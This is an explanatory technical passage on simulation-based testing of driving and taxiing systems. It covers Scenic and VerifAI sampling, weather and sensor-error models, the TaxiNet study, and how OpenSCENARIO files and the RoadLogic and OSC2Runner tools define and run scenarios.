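Scenic draws a behaviour's random values during the simulation. In one of the tutorial's examples, a car brakes when a pedestrian comes within a threshold distance. Scenic draws the threshold once, between 4 and 7 m, when the behaviour starts. It draws a new braking strength at every step in which the car brakes, from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at 0.5 and 1.

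Drawing the threshold once makes some drivers consistently more cautious than others. Braking strength is drawn repeatedly inside the loop, so its variations mostly cancel out. Over 20 steps, the average strength has a standard deviation of only about 0.0045, so all the cars brake almost equally hard overall. Drawing the strength once, outside the loop, would make some drivers brake consistently harder than others.

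The difference is greater for rare events. Suppose an author wants 1% of drivers to run a red light and has each driver decide with probability 0.01. If a loop repeats that decision at each of 100 steps while the driver waits, the probability of running the light is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Halving the step length doubles the number of decisions and raises the probability to 87%, even though the program is the same.

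### Scripted, triggered and reactive agents

The conclusions a test supports also depend on how much the other agents respond to the ego. A scripted agent performs the same actions at the same times in every run. This makes it useful for checking whether a software change has fixed a known failure, as long as the ego still arrives at the right moment. Suppose the ego and a crossing car each start 50 m from a junction and travel at 10 m/s, so that they meet after 5 seconds. If a software update lowers the ego's speed to 8 m/s, it arrives after 6.25 seconds, when the other car is already 12.5 m past the meeting point. The ego passes the test, but the test no longer checks how it handles crossing traffic. A scripted car will also drive into an ego that has stopped in front of it, which most human drivers would try to avoid.

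A triggered agent waits for a condition before carrying out its manoeuvre. In `PullOut`, the parked car moves when the ego is 15 m away, so the two still meet if the ego's speed changes. With the reaction time and brakes from the junction example in the first section, the ego needs the full 15 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 10.4 m from 8 m/s, so the test can reveal whether the ego passes parked cars too fast. But if the ego stops 16 m away and waits, the parked car never moves, and a tester who looks only at the result might count this as a success. After pulling out, the car follows its lane without reacting to the ego.

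A reactive agent, such as one running `Drive`, continually adjusts to its surroundings. Reactive agents can expose failures caused by interaction, such as two cars each waiting for the other or moving into the same gap. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) criticises earlier constraint-based generators for producing traffic that can't adapt, and presents agents that respond to an ego vehicle the generator doesn't control.

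Reactive agents, including those trained on recorded traffic, can also hide the ego's mistakes. If the ego cuts in and the car behind brakes hard enough to avoid a collision, the ego still satisfies a specification that forbids only collisions. Testers can catch such cases by also limiting how hard the ego may force others to brake.

### Searching for failures with VerifAI

VerifAI, the toolkit that found the orange car in the first section, automates the search for failures. A sampler chooses values for the scenario's parameters, the simulator runs the test, and a monitor computes the robustness value of the trace. This monitor scores the ego, whereas a Scenic monitor can reject the run. VerifAI stores the failures in a table that engineers can analyse for common features. The original version sent a starting configuration to the simulator and received a finished trace. In *Parallel and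 Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021), Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues made the connection two-way so that Scenic behaviours could respond during a run.

Dreossi and colleagues distinguish passive samplers, which ignore earlier results, from active samplers, which use those results to look for more failures. A passive sampler may draw values at random or use a Halton sequence, which spreads them evenly over the space. The cross-entropy sampler is active and gradually concentrates on values that have caused failures.

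An active sampler can get stuck on one kind of failure. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore added a sampler based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while still playing. It divides each parameter's range into buckets and gives bucket j the score

Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ),

where μⱼ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, Tⱼ is the number of tests there, and t is the total number of tests so far. The sampler chooses the bucket with the highest score. After 100 tests, a bucket with 20 failures in 50 tests scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. A bucket with no failures in 5 tests scores 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries that one next.

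The researchers compared the samplers on seven scenarios based on a US government list of situations that lead to crashes. They ran each scenario for 30 minutes in the driving simulator CARLA and counted a failure whenever the centres of the ego and another vehicle came within 5 m of each other. The cross-entropy sampler found the most failures, the bandit sampler found slightly fewer but more varied ones, and the Halton sampler found the fewest. Because the share of failing runs depends on the sampler, they calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability only for the Halton runs, which approximate uniform random sampling. Running five simulations in parallel produced 2.7 to 5 times as many tests.

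In another experiment, the ego and five other cars approached a junction, and the 5 m rule applied to each of the five separately, giving five rules. When the cross-entropy sampler counted only runs that broke all five rules as failures, it found none. The bandit sampler ranked the rules by priority and used runs that broke some of them to search for runs that broke more. With parallel simulation, it broke all five.

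### A red-light runner in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI and CARLA for an early demonstration of Scenic's behaviours. The ego approaches a junction to turn right, and its light turns green, but a crossing car runs the red light. The crossing car reacts to traffic by slowing down to keep a minimum distance from any car in front of it. A simple program drives the ego, obeying traffic lights, following lanes and avoiding collisions. It has no perception software, so its failures can't come from misread images.

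Three parameters varied between runs. The light changed when the distance between the two cars fell to a threshold drawn uniformly from 10 to 30 m. The crossing car's speed was drawn uniformly from 5 to 12 m/s, and the junction was a random four-way intersection on the map. The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 m apart at all times. In 2,000 runs on each of two CARLA maps, the ego car violated this requirement about 21% of the time on Town05 and about 17% on Town03.

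Most failures occurred when the light changed while the cars were 15 to 25 m apart. The ego's failure rate also varied widely between junctions, and was highest where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 m. When the researchers retested these junctions, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time, instead of one finishing its manoeuvre first. The crossing car's rule about cars in front of it presumably helped little when the ego was beside it. An engineer can act on this finding without knowing how common such junctions are.

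The percentages are much harder to use outside the experiment because they depend on the chosen ranges and maps. If the threshold had ranged from 10 to 50 m and no run had failed above 30 m, the 21% failure rate would have fallen to 10.5% with the same ego. With 2,000 independent runs on each map, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four percentage points between them, so Town05's junctions were probably harder for the ego.

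Above all, every run contains a red-light runner. To estimate a failure rate on real roads, an engineer would also need to know how often a turning car meets one. If that happened in one turn in 10,000, a 21% failure rate would mean about two violations per 100,000 turns. This estimate also assumes that real speeds, distances and junctions follow the experiment's distributions, and that the simulated cars behave like real ones.

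More recent projects use complete driving systems as the ego. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) generates Scenic programs from descriptions of crashes and traffic rules and runs them in CARLA, where the open-source driving system Autoware controls the ego. *VAST* (2026) connects Scenic to Autoware through the AWSIM simulator. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) had already applied the approach on a test track, where one scenario involved a hesitating pedestrian.

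## How weather, visibility and sensor errors are described

The ego in the red-light experiment had no perception software, so rain and darkness could not affect it. A system that relies on cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) can fail because of a low sun or a wet road, so its environment model has to include such conditions. A scenario writer can include them in three ways. The first is to pass settings such as the time of day to the renderer, which produces the simulator's images. The second is to constrain which objects are visible from where. The third is to skip the images and add errors to the true values that perception software would otherwise have to estimate.

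### Weather as a setting

Scenic represents weather as a global parameter. Given `param rain = Range(0, 100)`, Scenic draws a number, stores it with the scene and passes it to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues state that global parameters "have no semantics in Scenic", so nothing in the language connects `rain` with drops, wet roads or blurred images. If the simulator's interface doesn't use a parameter of that name, the program still runs, but the value has no effect on the simulated weather.

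The effect of a rain setting varies between simulators. CARLA has separate scales from 0 to 100 for precipitation and water on the ground, so a program can combine heavy rain with a dry road. In monoDrive, the setting that controls the visible rain also weakens the lidar signal. In a simulator where rain changes only the camera images, the same test would not show how rain affects lidar.

OpenSCENARIO describes weather in physical units. ASAM's *Environment actions* documents the commands in its constraint language: `environment.rain(20.0mmph)` specifies 20 mm of rain an hour, and `environment.fog(0.2km)` specifies a visual range of 200 m. Cloud cover is in oktas, or eighths of the sky. A scenario writer can set the sun's position directly or give a place, date and time from which the simulator calculates it. The XML format has similar elements and, according to ASAM's *Class Weather*, also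 accepts an image of the sky.

These units specify the weather precisely but don't determine the resulting sensor data. ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML format explains that the standard does not specify how a simulator should interpret the weather. ASAM's *Environment actors* defines the visual range in fog for visible light, so lidar and radar models need their own rules. To run the rain example in CARLA, a converter has to turn 20 mm an hour into a number from 0 to 100. Given the same file, a converter that treats 100 as 50 mm an hour would set the rain to 40, while one that treats 100 as 100 mm an hour would set it to 20.

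Information can also get lost between tools. The Open Simulation Interface is a data format for connecting simulators with sensor models. Its *osi3::EnvironmentalConditions Struct Reference* sorts precipitation into classes from "none" to "extreme", so a sensor model that reads only the class can't distinguish two rates within it. *Environmental conditions* (2020), from the open-source traffic simulator openPASS, notes that OpenSCENARIO and this interface interpreted weather differently. At the time, openPASS also overwrote the weather settings in the OpenSCENARIO file with its own random ones. ScenarioRunner, which runs OpenSCENARIO files in CARLA, can set the weather at the start but cannot change it later, according to its *OpenSCENARIO Support*, so it can't simulate a car driving into a sudden shower.

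Even so, a crude weather setting can expose a weakness. In their Grand Theft Auto V study, first published in 2019, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a 2017 neural network that finds cars in images. They trained it on 4,000 game images containing one to four cars, at all times of day and in the default mix of the game's 14 weather types. Precision was 83.1% on new images of the same kind, 85.7% on sunny noons and 72.8% on rainy midnights. Recall was 92.6%, 94.3% and 92.8%, respectively. At rainy midnights, the network therefore found about the same share of cars as usual, but its detections were wrong almost twice as often as at sunny noons.

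The researchers suggested that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since rain was less likely than sunshine in the default mix. But their test changed the light and the weather together, so it does not show which caused the errors. Testing on images of rainy noons and clear midnights could have separated their effects.

### Lines of sight

Scenic can use ray tracing to determine whether one object hides another. An object counts as visible if at least one unobstructed ray reaches it within the viewer's range, according to Scenic's *Visibility System*. For the junction where a parked van hides a stalled car, an author can write `require not (ego can see stalledCar)`. A behaviour can use the same check to make a driver respond only to cars in view.

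By this rule, a car counts as visible even if only its wing mirror is showing, though few detectors would recognise a car from that alone. The check can also miss a narrow post that falls between the rays, which are about 17 cm apart at a distance of 50 m when there are five per degree. The scenario writer can match the number of rays to a camera's resolution, such as 1920 by 1080, but checks with many rays can be slow.

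The phrase `on visible road` is less strict than `can see`. It picks a point within the ego's viewing angle and range without checking for obstructions, so the new car may end up behind a building. Weather doesn't affect either one. If a program sets the fog to a visual range of 50 m and leaves the ego's `visibleDistance` at 200 m, a car 100 m away still counts as visible. To keep the fog's visual range and `visibleDistance` consistent, the program has to set both from the same value.

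These checks only determine which scenes Scenic generates. The simulator renders the images, and the perception software interprets them. Fremont and colleagues used this setup to improve SqueezeDet's detection of partly hidden cars. Their Scenic program placed one car 4 to 10 m behind another, as seen from the camera, and shifted it 1.25 to 2.75 m to one side so that part of it stayed visible.

The researchers first trained the network on 5,000 images from an existing dataset, which others had collected by letting the game's own software drive around at random. Precision on the partly hidden cars was 62.8%. When they replaced 5% of the training images with images from their program, precision rose to 68.9%, while precision on the original kind of image stayed at about 73%. Individual runs varied by several percentage points, but these figures are averages over eight runs for each training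 set, so the improvement is probably real.

### Errors added to true values

An error model replaces the images with a rule for how the ego's information differs from the truth. For a sensor that measures the distance d to an obstacle, a simple rule is

reading = d + b + e, with probability 1 − p, and no reading, with probability p.

The bias b stays the same throughout a run, and the noise e is a new random number for each reading. Tests with such a model run quickly because the simulator doesn't have to render anything. Case studies in contract-based verification use error models for radar, laser and satellite positioning.

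Missing readings, or dropouts, matter most when they come in a row. Suppose the stalled car comes into view at 25 m, and the ego approaches at 10 m/s and takes ten readings a second. To stop more than 5 m short, it has to detect the car before the distance falls to 20 m, which leaves the readings at 25, 24, 23, 22 and 21 m. If each reading is missing independently with probability 0.3, the ego misses all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If the dropouts instead have a cause that lasts for the whole approach, such as dark paint that reflects little laser light, the ego misses all five in 30% of runs. The dropout rate per reading is 30% in both cases, but the ego breaks its rule over 100 times as often in the second.

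Real sensor errors follow patterns of this kind. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 survey, reports that depth-sensor noise depends on distance and on the surface, and that readings tend to be missing at object edges. A model with independent noise and dropouts omits these patterns.

Scenic provides the probability distributions for an error model, but the author has to write the rule and make sure the ego receives the altered values. The `mutate` statement moves the car itself, not the ego's estimate of where the car is. OpenSCENARIO's XML format has an action that shows or hides an object separately for graphics, sensors and other traffic. ASAM's *Class VisibilityAction* gives the example of a false positive, an object that the front camera and the lidar detect although it does not exist for other road users. The action has no setting for the size or probability of an error. It refers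 to sensors by name, so the scenario's author and the simulator's provider have to agree on what the names mean.

An error model contains only errors that someone has thought of or measured. Rendered images can reveal others, as a study of an aircraft showed.

### The aircraft-taxiing study

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. They ran the whole system in the flight simulator X-Plane and used a Scenic program to choose the conditions.

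The program varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's heading and position along and across the runway. It drew the time uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. With probability 2/3 there was no rain, and all six cloud types were equally likely. Otherwise the rain setting was between 25% and 100%, and the program allowed only cloud types that can produce rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. It had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

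The lower limit for rain was 25% because the simulator seemed to draw no rain below about that value. With a range of 0% to 100%, about a quarter of the "rainy" runs would have looked dry, and nothing in the Scenic program would have shown this.

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Some causes were easy to find. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. But TaxiNet also did badly in clear weather at 2 pm, when the images were bright, and did better at that hour under dark clouds.

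The researchers noticed in the images that the aircraft's shadow came into view shortly after noon and was much fainter under clouds. They ran a new program with clear skies, varying only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows, so a simulator that did not draw them would not have revealed the problem.

To find out which component was at fault, the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused all the failures.

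They then retrained the network on images from the Scenic program, keeping the size of the training set the same:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread (Halton) samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

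The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Extra images of a hard case can also make a network worse. When the researchers further trained the network in the second row with 20% more images, all from the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

The researchers acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is still far too high for an aircraft. The new training images also came from the same simulator as the tests, X-Plane, and had nearly the same distribution, so the improvement may not carry over fully to photographs of a real runway.

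### How far simulated sensor data differ from real data

The most direct way to measure this gap is to give one network matching pairs of real and simulated images and compare its outputs. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses pairs from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of those drives frame by frame from the same camera positions. It compares three networks, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Each network stays fixed, so any difference between its outputs for a pair must come from the images.

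*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real sensor data with data from pure simulation and from mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated camera images scored 0.21 and the mixed-reality images 0.93. Mixed reality also reduced the lidar error by more than 60%. The study found that the perception gap in pure simulation, especially for the camera, contributed to driving failures. This could not have been inferred from the similarity score alone, because images can differ in ways that a network ignores.

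A 2026 competition on roadside lidar shows that a realism score can be misleading. Participants trained detectors only on synthetic scans, which the organisers scored for realism, and then tested the detectors on real scans. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (Upganlawar, 2026) reports a realism score of 0.925 but a detection score (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.438. Measuring how much of the shortfall was due to the simulation would require training the same detector on real scans.

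About 31% of the points in the real reference scan were null returns, which the data format records as (0, 0, 0). The synthetic scans had none, and one component of the realism score stayed near its minimum until Upganlawar modelled null returns, in effect adding a dropout model to the simulated lidar.

The competition measured how well training on simulated data prepares a detector for real data, but safety testing usually requires a detector trained on real data to work on simulated data. The detector may fail because of a rendering flaw that wouldn't occur on a real road, or pass because the simulated scans are cleaner than real ones.

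Another entry, *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), traced its scores to four differences between the real sites and their simulated copies, or digital twins. The twins' scans had about 220,000 points, while the organisers had cropped the test scans to 50,000. Objects in the twins were smaller and sparser, with tighter bounding boxes than the human annotations, and one twin was misaligned with the real sensor. The twins also had no walking pedestrians, which a more accurate lidar simulation would not have fixed because the pedestrians were missing from the scenario itself. Correcting the synthetic data improved the score more than any change to the detector did.

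## What OpenSCENARIO files specify and how tools run them

A Scenic program specifies the probabilities of the situations it generates, but an OpenSCENARIO file often leaves them to the tool that runs it. How much the tool has to supply depends on which of the two OpenSCENARIO standards the file follows.

In its concept paper for OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM planned to make the constraint language a full superset of the XML format. It has since dropped that plan and now describes the two as separate standards developed in parallel, whose alignment it encourages but does not require (ASAM, 2026). The XML format is mainly for precise, predictable scenarios, while the constraint language is for large-scale testing with more abstract, reusable descriptions. The constraint language's forerunner was M-SDL, a scenario language from Foretellix, a company that ASAM lists among the standard's authors.

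### Storyboards, triggers and actions

The current version of the XML format is 1.4.0. ASAM (2026) gives its release date as 19 May 2026, although the specification's revision history lists 8 May.

An OpenSCENARIO XML file describes a scenario as a storyboard. The first part, `Init`, sets the starting positions and speeds and can't contain conditional behaviour, according to ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities*. The stories come next, and each consists of acts. Within an act, manoeuvre groups assign manoeuvres to particular vehicles or pedestrians. A manoeuvre is a list of events, and each event combines a trigger with one or more actions.

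For an overtaking manoeuvre, `Init` might place a fast car 40 m behind a slow one in the same lane. The first event has the trigger "the gap is less than 15 m" and the action "change to the left lane". The second has the trigger "the fast car is 8 m ahead" and the action "change back to the right lane". The file specifies every step, so the simulator doesn't have to plan the manoeuvre.

A trigger is a combination of conditions that is either true or false at each moment. According to ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers*, a condition can also depend on its earlier values. An author can therefore make an event fire only at the moment the gap falls below 15 m. But if the starting gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20 m, it is already below 15 m in half of the runs. In those runs, the trigger never fires and the fast car stays in its lane, unless the gap first widens past 15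 m.

ASAM's *8.4 Storyboard element execution* explains that an act without a start trigger begins when the storyboard begins. The act ends when all its manoeuvre groups have finished or a stop trigger fires.

The format leaves out much of what a test needs, including driver models, detailed vehicle dynamics and test verdicts. ASAM also doesn't expect two simulators to produce the same results from one file. Tools may support only part of the standard, as ScenarioRunner does with version 1.0. Because the format has no element for pass/fail criteria, ScenarioRunner users can write them as stop triggers.

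### Distributions in a separate file

Parameters in an XML scenario have fixed default values. To vary them, the author writes a second file that refers to the first and replaces those values. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* divides the possible distributions into deterministic and stochastic ones. The following stochastic example draws the slow car's speed uniformly between 60 and 100 km/h, which the format expresses in metres per second:

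```
<ParameterValueDistribution>
  <ScenarioFile filepath="overtake.xosc"/>
  <Stochastic numberOfTestRuns="1000" randomSeed="7">
    <StochasticDistribution parameterName="v_slow">
      <UniformDistribution>
        <Range lowerLimit="16.7" upperLimit="27.8"/>
      </UniformDistribution>
    </StochasticDistribution>
  </Stochastic>
</ParameterValueDistribution>
```

The author can also choose a normal, log-normal or Poisson distribution, a histogram, or a list of values with probabilities. The tool sets all parameters when it loads the scenario, so they stay the same throughout the run. A distribution file can make one driver brake harder than another, but it can't redraw the braking strength at every step, whereas a Scenic behaviour can.

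Deterministic distributions specify a set of values for each parameter, and the tool runs every combination. If the file lists speeds of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 km/h for each of the two cars, the tool runs 25 combinations. In 15 of them the "fast" car is no faster than the slow one, so it can't overtake.

Stochastic distributions have the same problem, because each one varies a single parameter independently of the others. If both speeds are uniform between 60 and 100 km/h, half the runs contain no overtaking. The format has no statement like Scenic's `require` to discard those runs.

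The author can make the speeds depend on each other in two ways. The first is to write a deterministic list of complete value sets, which could contain just the ten pairs in which the fast car is faster, but these sets have no probabilities. The second is to calculate the fast car's speed from parameters. ASAM's *9.2 Expressions* allows an attribute to be an expression built from parameters, so an author can draw `v_slow` and a separate parameter `gain`, and set the fast car's speed to their sum. If `gain` is uniform between 10 and 30 km/h, the fast car is always faster, and the two speeds have a correlation of about 0.89.

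So the XML format can express some dependence between parameters, but only if the author can rewrite it as a formula over independent parameters. This is easy for a speed difference but would be much harder for a measured joint distribution of speed, gap and vehicle type.

### An overtaking manoeuvre as constraints

ASAM released version 2.2.0 of the constraint language on 19 March 2026. The following file combines the distances from Bartocci and colleagues' overtaking scenario, described in the first section, with limits on the speeds:

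```
scenario overtake:
    slow: vehicle
    fast: vehicle
    v_slow: speed
    v_fast: speed
    keep(v_slow in [60kph..100kph])
    keep(v_fast in [60kph..100kph])
    keep(v_fast > v_slow)

    do parallel(overlap: equal):
        slow.drive() with:
            speed(v_slow)
        serial:
            pull_out: fast.drive() with:
                position(distance: [10m..20m], behind: slow, at: start)
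                lane(same_as: slow, at: start)
                lane(side: left, side_of: slow, at: end)
            go_past: fast.drive() with:
                speed(v_fast)
                position(distance: [1m..10m], ahead_of: slow, at: end)
            move_in: fast.drive() with:
                position(distance: [5m..10m], ahead_of: slow, at: end)
                lane(same_as: slow, at: end)
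```

The two vehicles are actors, which are objects whose properties change over time. Each `keep` line is a constraint that the values must satisfy. The third directly requires the fast car to be faster than the other, a condition the XML format could enforce only through arithmetic.

The lines under `with:` are modifiers, which restrict an action such as `drive()`. A modifier with `at: start` or `at: end` applies only at the start or end of the action. One without either, such as `speed(v_slow)`, applies throughout the action.

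`serial` places the three phases one after another. In the semantics chapter of version 2.0, ASAM defines this through traces. The scenario accepts a trace if it can be cut into consecutive pieces so that each phase accepts its piece. `parallel` requires its parts to overlap. By default they only have to start together, and with `overlap: equal` they must also end together.

A third operator, `one_of`, accepts a trace if at least one of several alternatives matches it. An author could use it to let the fast car either move back in or stay in the left lane. Scenic's `do choose` can weight such alternatives, but `one_of` cannot, so a tool that picked the first alternative every time would still follow the standard.

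Anything the file doesn't restrict can vary. In ASAM's example, a car starts a phase at 0 km/h and ends it at 10 km/h, but it may exceed 10 km/h or even roll backwards in between. In the overtaking scenario, the fast car's speed is also unrestricted while it pulls out.

The tool must also provide the code that moves the cars. ASAM's *8.15 Standard library* states that the library files supplied with the standard are not fully functional and that implementers have to write the actions and modifiers themselves. ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* distinguishes actions that reproduce a movement exactly, even one no real car could perform, from actions that respect physical limits and may miss their targets.

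### One file, two failure rates

In the constraint language, a range denotes all the values between its bounds and assigns them no probabilities. ASAM acknowledges in the introduction to version 2.2.0 that the language has no built-in distribution function for parameter values. It recommends calling external methods from the scenario file instead. These are functions written in another language, such as C++.

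Two tools can therefore follow the standard and still sample the same file with different probabilities. In the overtaking scenario, one tool could draw both speeds uniformly between 60 and 100 km/h and discard the pair if `v_fast` isn't greater than `v_slow`. This keeps half of all pairs. The slow car can exceed 90 km/h in a kept pair only if both draws exceed 90, which happens in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of all pairs. Half of those are kept too, so the slow car exceeds 90 km/h in 1/16 of the kept pairs, or 6.25%.

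Another tool draws `v_slow` first, uniformly between 60 and 100 km/h, then draws `v_fast` uniformly between `v_slow` and 100. It never has to discard a draw. The slow car now exceeds 90 km/h in a quarter of the runs.

Suppose the ego is the slow car and fails only when cruising above 90 km/h. The first tool reports a failure rate of 6.25% and the second 25%, although the file, the ego and the support are the same. A third tool might return 60 and 61 km/h every time and find no failures at all. ASAM's semantics allows all three. Its examples include a tool that produces only one of the possible traces, as well as tools designed to produce a representative variety or to reach a coverage goal quickly.

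In Scenic, the person writing the scenario makes this choice. Two uniform ranges with `require v_fast > v_slow` give the first tool's distribution, and setting `v_fast = v_slow + Range(0, 1) * (100 - v_slow)` gives the second tool's. Readers can work out which distribution either program defines, though it may be a poor model of real traffic.

ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to add distributions to the constraint language with external methods. The scenario file contains a line such as `keep(speed == random.my_normal(...))`, and the C++ code that implements the method draws the number. Readers therefore need both the file and the code to know the distribution.

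Even a named distribution may be ambiguous. One example in the annex draws a speed from a Poisson distribution with an expected value of 70 km/h. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so the spread of speeds depends on the unit used in the calculation. If the code works in km/h, the standard deviation is about 8.4 km/h. If it first converts the speed to metres per second, the mean becomes 19.4 and the standard deviation 4.4 m/s, or about 16 km/h. The annex also has a normal distribution with a "variance" of 20 in units of speed, although the variance of a speed has units of speed squared. One programmer might treat the 20 as a variance, which gives a standard deviation of 4.5, and another as the standard deviation itself.

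### From constraints to a run: RoadLogic

A tool that runs a constraint-language file must find a trace that satisfies every constraint. Commercial tools such as Foretellix's Foretify do this, but their methods are proprietary. Bartocci and colleagues built RoadLogic, which they believe is the first open-source tool to generate simulations from such a file and check them against its constraints.

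RoadLogic first translates the file into a symbolic automaton, a state machine whose transitions depend on conditions such as "the fast car is in the lane to the left of the slow car". For overtaking, the automaton has a state for each phase and moves to the next when the current phase's end condition holds.

Next, RoadLogic turns the automaton into a planning problem for an answer-set solver, a program that searches for sets of facts consistent with logical rules. To keep the search manageable, it divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into steps of, for example, one second. At each step, the solver chooses one change of speed and lane for every vehicle. It starts with a short plan and adds steps until the plan meets all the conditions in the right order.

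The solver also needs rules that the scenario file doesn't contain, so RoadLogic forbids collisions, stopping after the start, and changing lanes twice in quick succession. These rules narrow the set of possible traces. For example, RoadLogic would never generate a trace in which a car stops while overtaking, even though the file might allow it.

The plan is a list of cells and times, which a real car could not follow exactly. RoadLogic therefore passes them as waypoints to FrenetiX, a motion planner that computes smooth trajectories within the limits of vehicle dynamics. The cars drive these trajectories in CommonRoad, a simulation framework. A monitor then checks the recorded trace against the original automaton. If the trace doesn't match, RoadLogic rejects the run and makes a new plan.

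In tests, RoadLogic generated ten runs of each of seven scenarios: car following, a lane change, and five kinds of overtaking or obstacle avoidance. All 70 runs passed the monitor. Most took minutes to produce, and simulation usually took longer than planning.

However, the runs of each scenario were very similar, because the solver searches depth-first and a new plan tends to differ from the previous one only in its last step. If a tester runs a scenario ten times, the distribution of overtaking manoeuvres therefore results from the solver's search order rather than from anyone's choice.

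To get more variety, the researchers generated 50 runs per scenario, sampling parameters such as the starting distances and giving the solver a new problem each time. The cars' paths varied much more, but some runs failed the monitor and others timed out before there was anything to simulate. If certain starting distances often lead to timeouts, they will be rarer among the finished runs than among the sampled values. The researchers measured variety by comparing which cells of the road the vehicles occupied, so two runs on the same path at very different speeds would count as alike.

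One run passed the monitor without a real overtaking manoeuvre. The rear car moved into the left lane, and the front car then moved into that lane behind it. The cars ended up in the same lane in the opposite order, as the file required. The listing above would also allow this, because it doesn't require the slow car to stay in its lane.

Adding one more constraint fixes this, and the test set already included an overtaking scenario with that constraint. It was the hardest of the seven scenarios for RoadLogic. The fast car had to change lanes twice, which required a longer plan. It was the only scenario in which planning took longer than simulation, and it often timed out when the parameters varied. The loose description took little computation partly because it allowed an easier manoeuvre.

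RoadLogic covers only part of the language. Its constraints apply at the start or end of a phase, so it can't require `speed(v_slow)` to hold throughout. It doesn't yet support events or non-motorway roads, and the tests involved only two or three vehicles.

### Behaviour trees in CARLA

*Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) describes a compiler that uses no solver. The compiler parses the file, links each name to its definition and checks the types. It then builds a behaviour tree, whose branches determine which actions run in sequence and which run at the same time. CARLA runs the tree step by step. Constraints marked `at: start` place the vehicles before the run begins, and feedback controllers adjust throttle and brakes to reach the required speeds.

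The same researchers develop this design further in *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026). They criticise RoadLogic's external solver for introducing delays that would disrupt a simulation running in fixed steps. But RoadLogic finishes its plan before the simulation starts, so the solver slows preparation, not the simulation itself. The solver also searches for speeds and timings that will satisfy a condition at the end of a phase, which the behaviour tree doesn't do.

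In the demonstration scenario for both tools, a lorry overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and brakes. The file fixes the speeds and distances, so there is little to search for. It also scripts the ego vehicle, including when it changes lanes and flashes its headlights, so the demonstration tests only whether the tool carries out the file's instructions.

The researchers measured how precisely OSC2Runner does this. One vehicle reacted to another's signal after 100 milliseconds, which is two simulation steps. In a separate test, the ego braked from 80 km/h on dry and wet roads:

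| Road and braking command | Distance predicted by a simple formula | Distance in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, as hard as possible | 20.6 m | 28.3 m |
| Dry, smooth | 98.7 m | 95.2 m |
| Wet, as hard as possible | 70.5 m | 125.4 m |

The formula assumes that the car brakes at its peak deceleration the whole time. On the wet road the peak was 3.5 m/s², but a stopping distance of 125.4 m implies an average of only about 2 m/s². Gamage and Gamage attribute the extra 55 m to tyre slip and hydroplaning and treat it as evidence of physical realism. But they compared the simulation with a formula, not a real car, so the test can't show that the simulation is realistic. It does show how much the tool and simulator contribute to the result. For example, OSC2Runner interprets the word `smooth` in the file as a limit of 2.5 m/s², but another tool could choose a different limit.

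OSC2Runner's treatment of `one_of` could also cause trouble when people exchange files. In the demonstration, the lorry drives at a set speed until it is far enough ahead to cut in. The file expresses this by putting the driving action and a `wait` for the required distance under `one_of`. OSC2Runner runs both at once and stops when either finishes, so the lorry cuts in at the right moment. By ASAM's definition, though, a trace needs to fit only one of the alternatives, so a lorry that drove at the set speed and cut in before reaching the required distance would also fit. The standard's `until` directive expresses the intention more reliably because it ends an action exactly when an event occurs.

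Both tools lack models of pedestrians' intentions, right of way at complicated junctions, and probabilistic weather. Their Python code may also run more slowly when traffic is dense. Gamage and Gamage describe OSC2Runner as compliant with version 2.2 of the standard, but list full compliance with 2.2.0 as future work.

### When the ego prevents the intended scenario

A tool can control the other vehicles, but the driving system under test makes its own decisions for the ego vehicle. ASAM recognises that these decisions may force traffic into a state that violates the scenario's constraints. The run is then rejected. ASAM applies test criteria only to runs that are examples of the scenario, so a rejected run does not count as a failed test.

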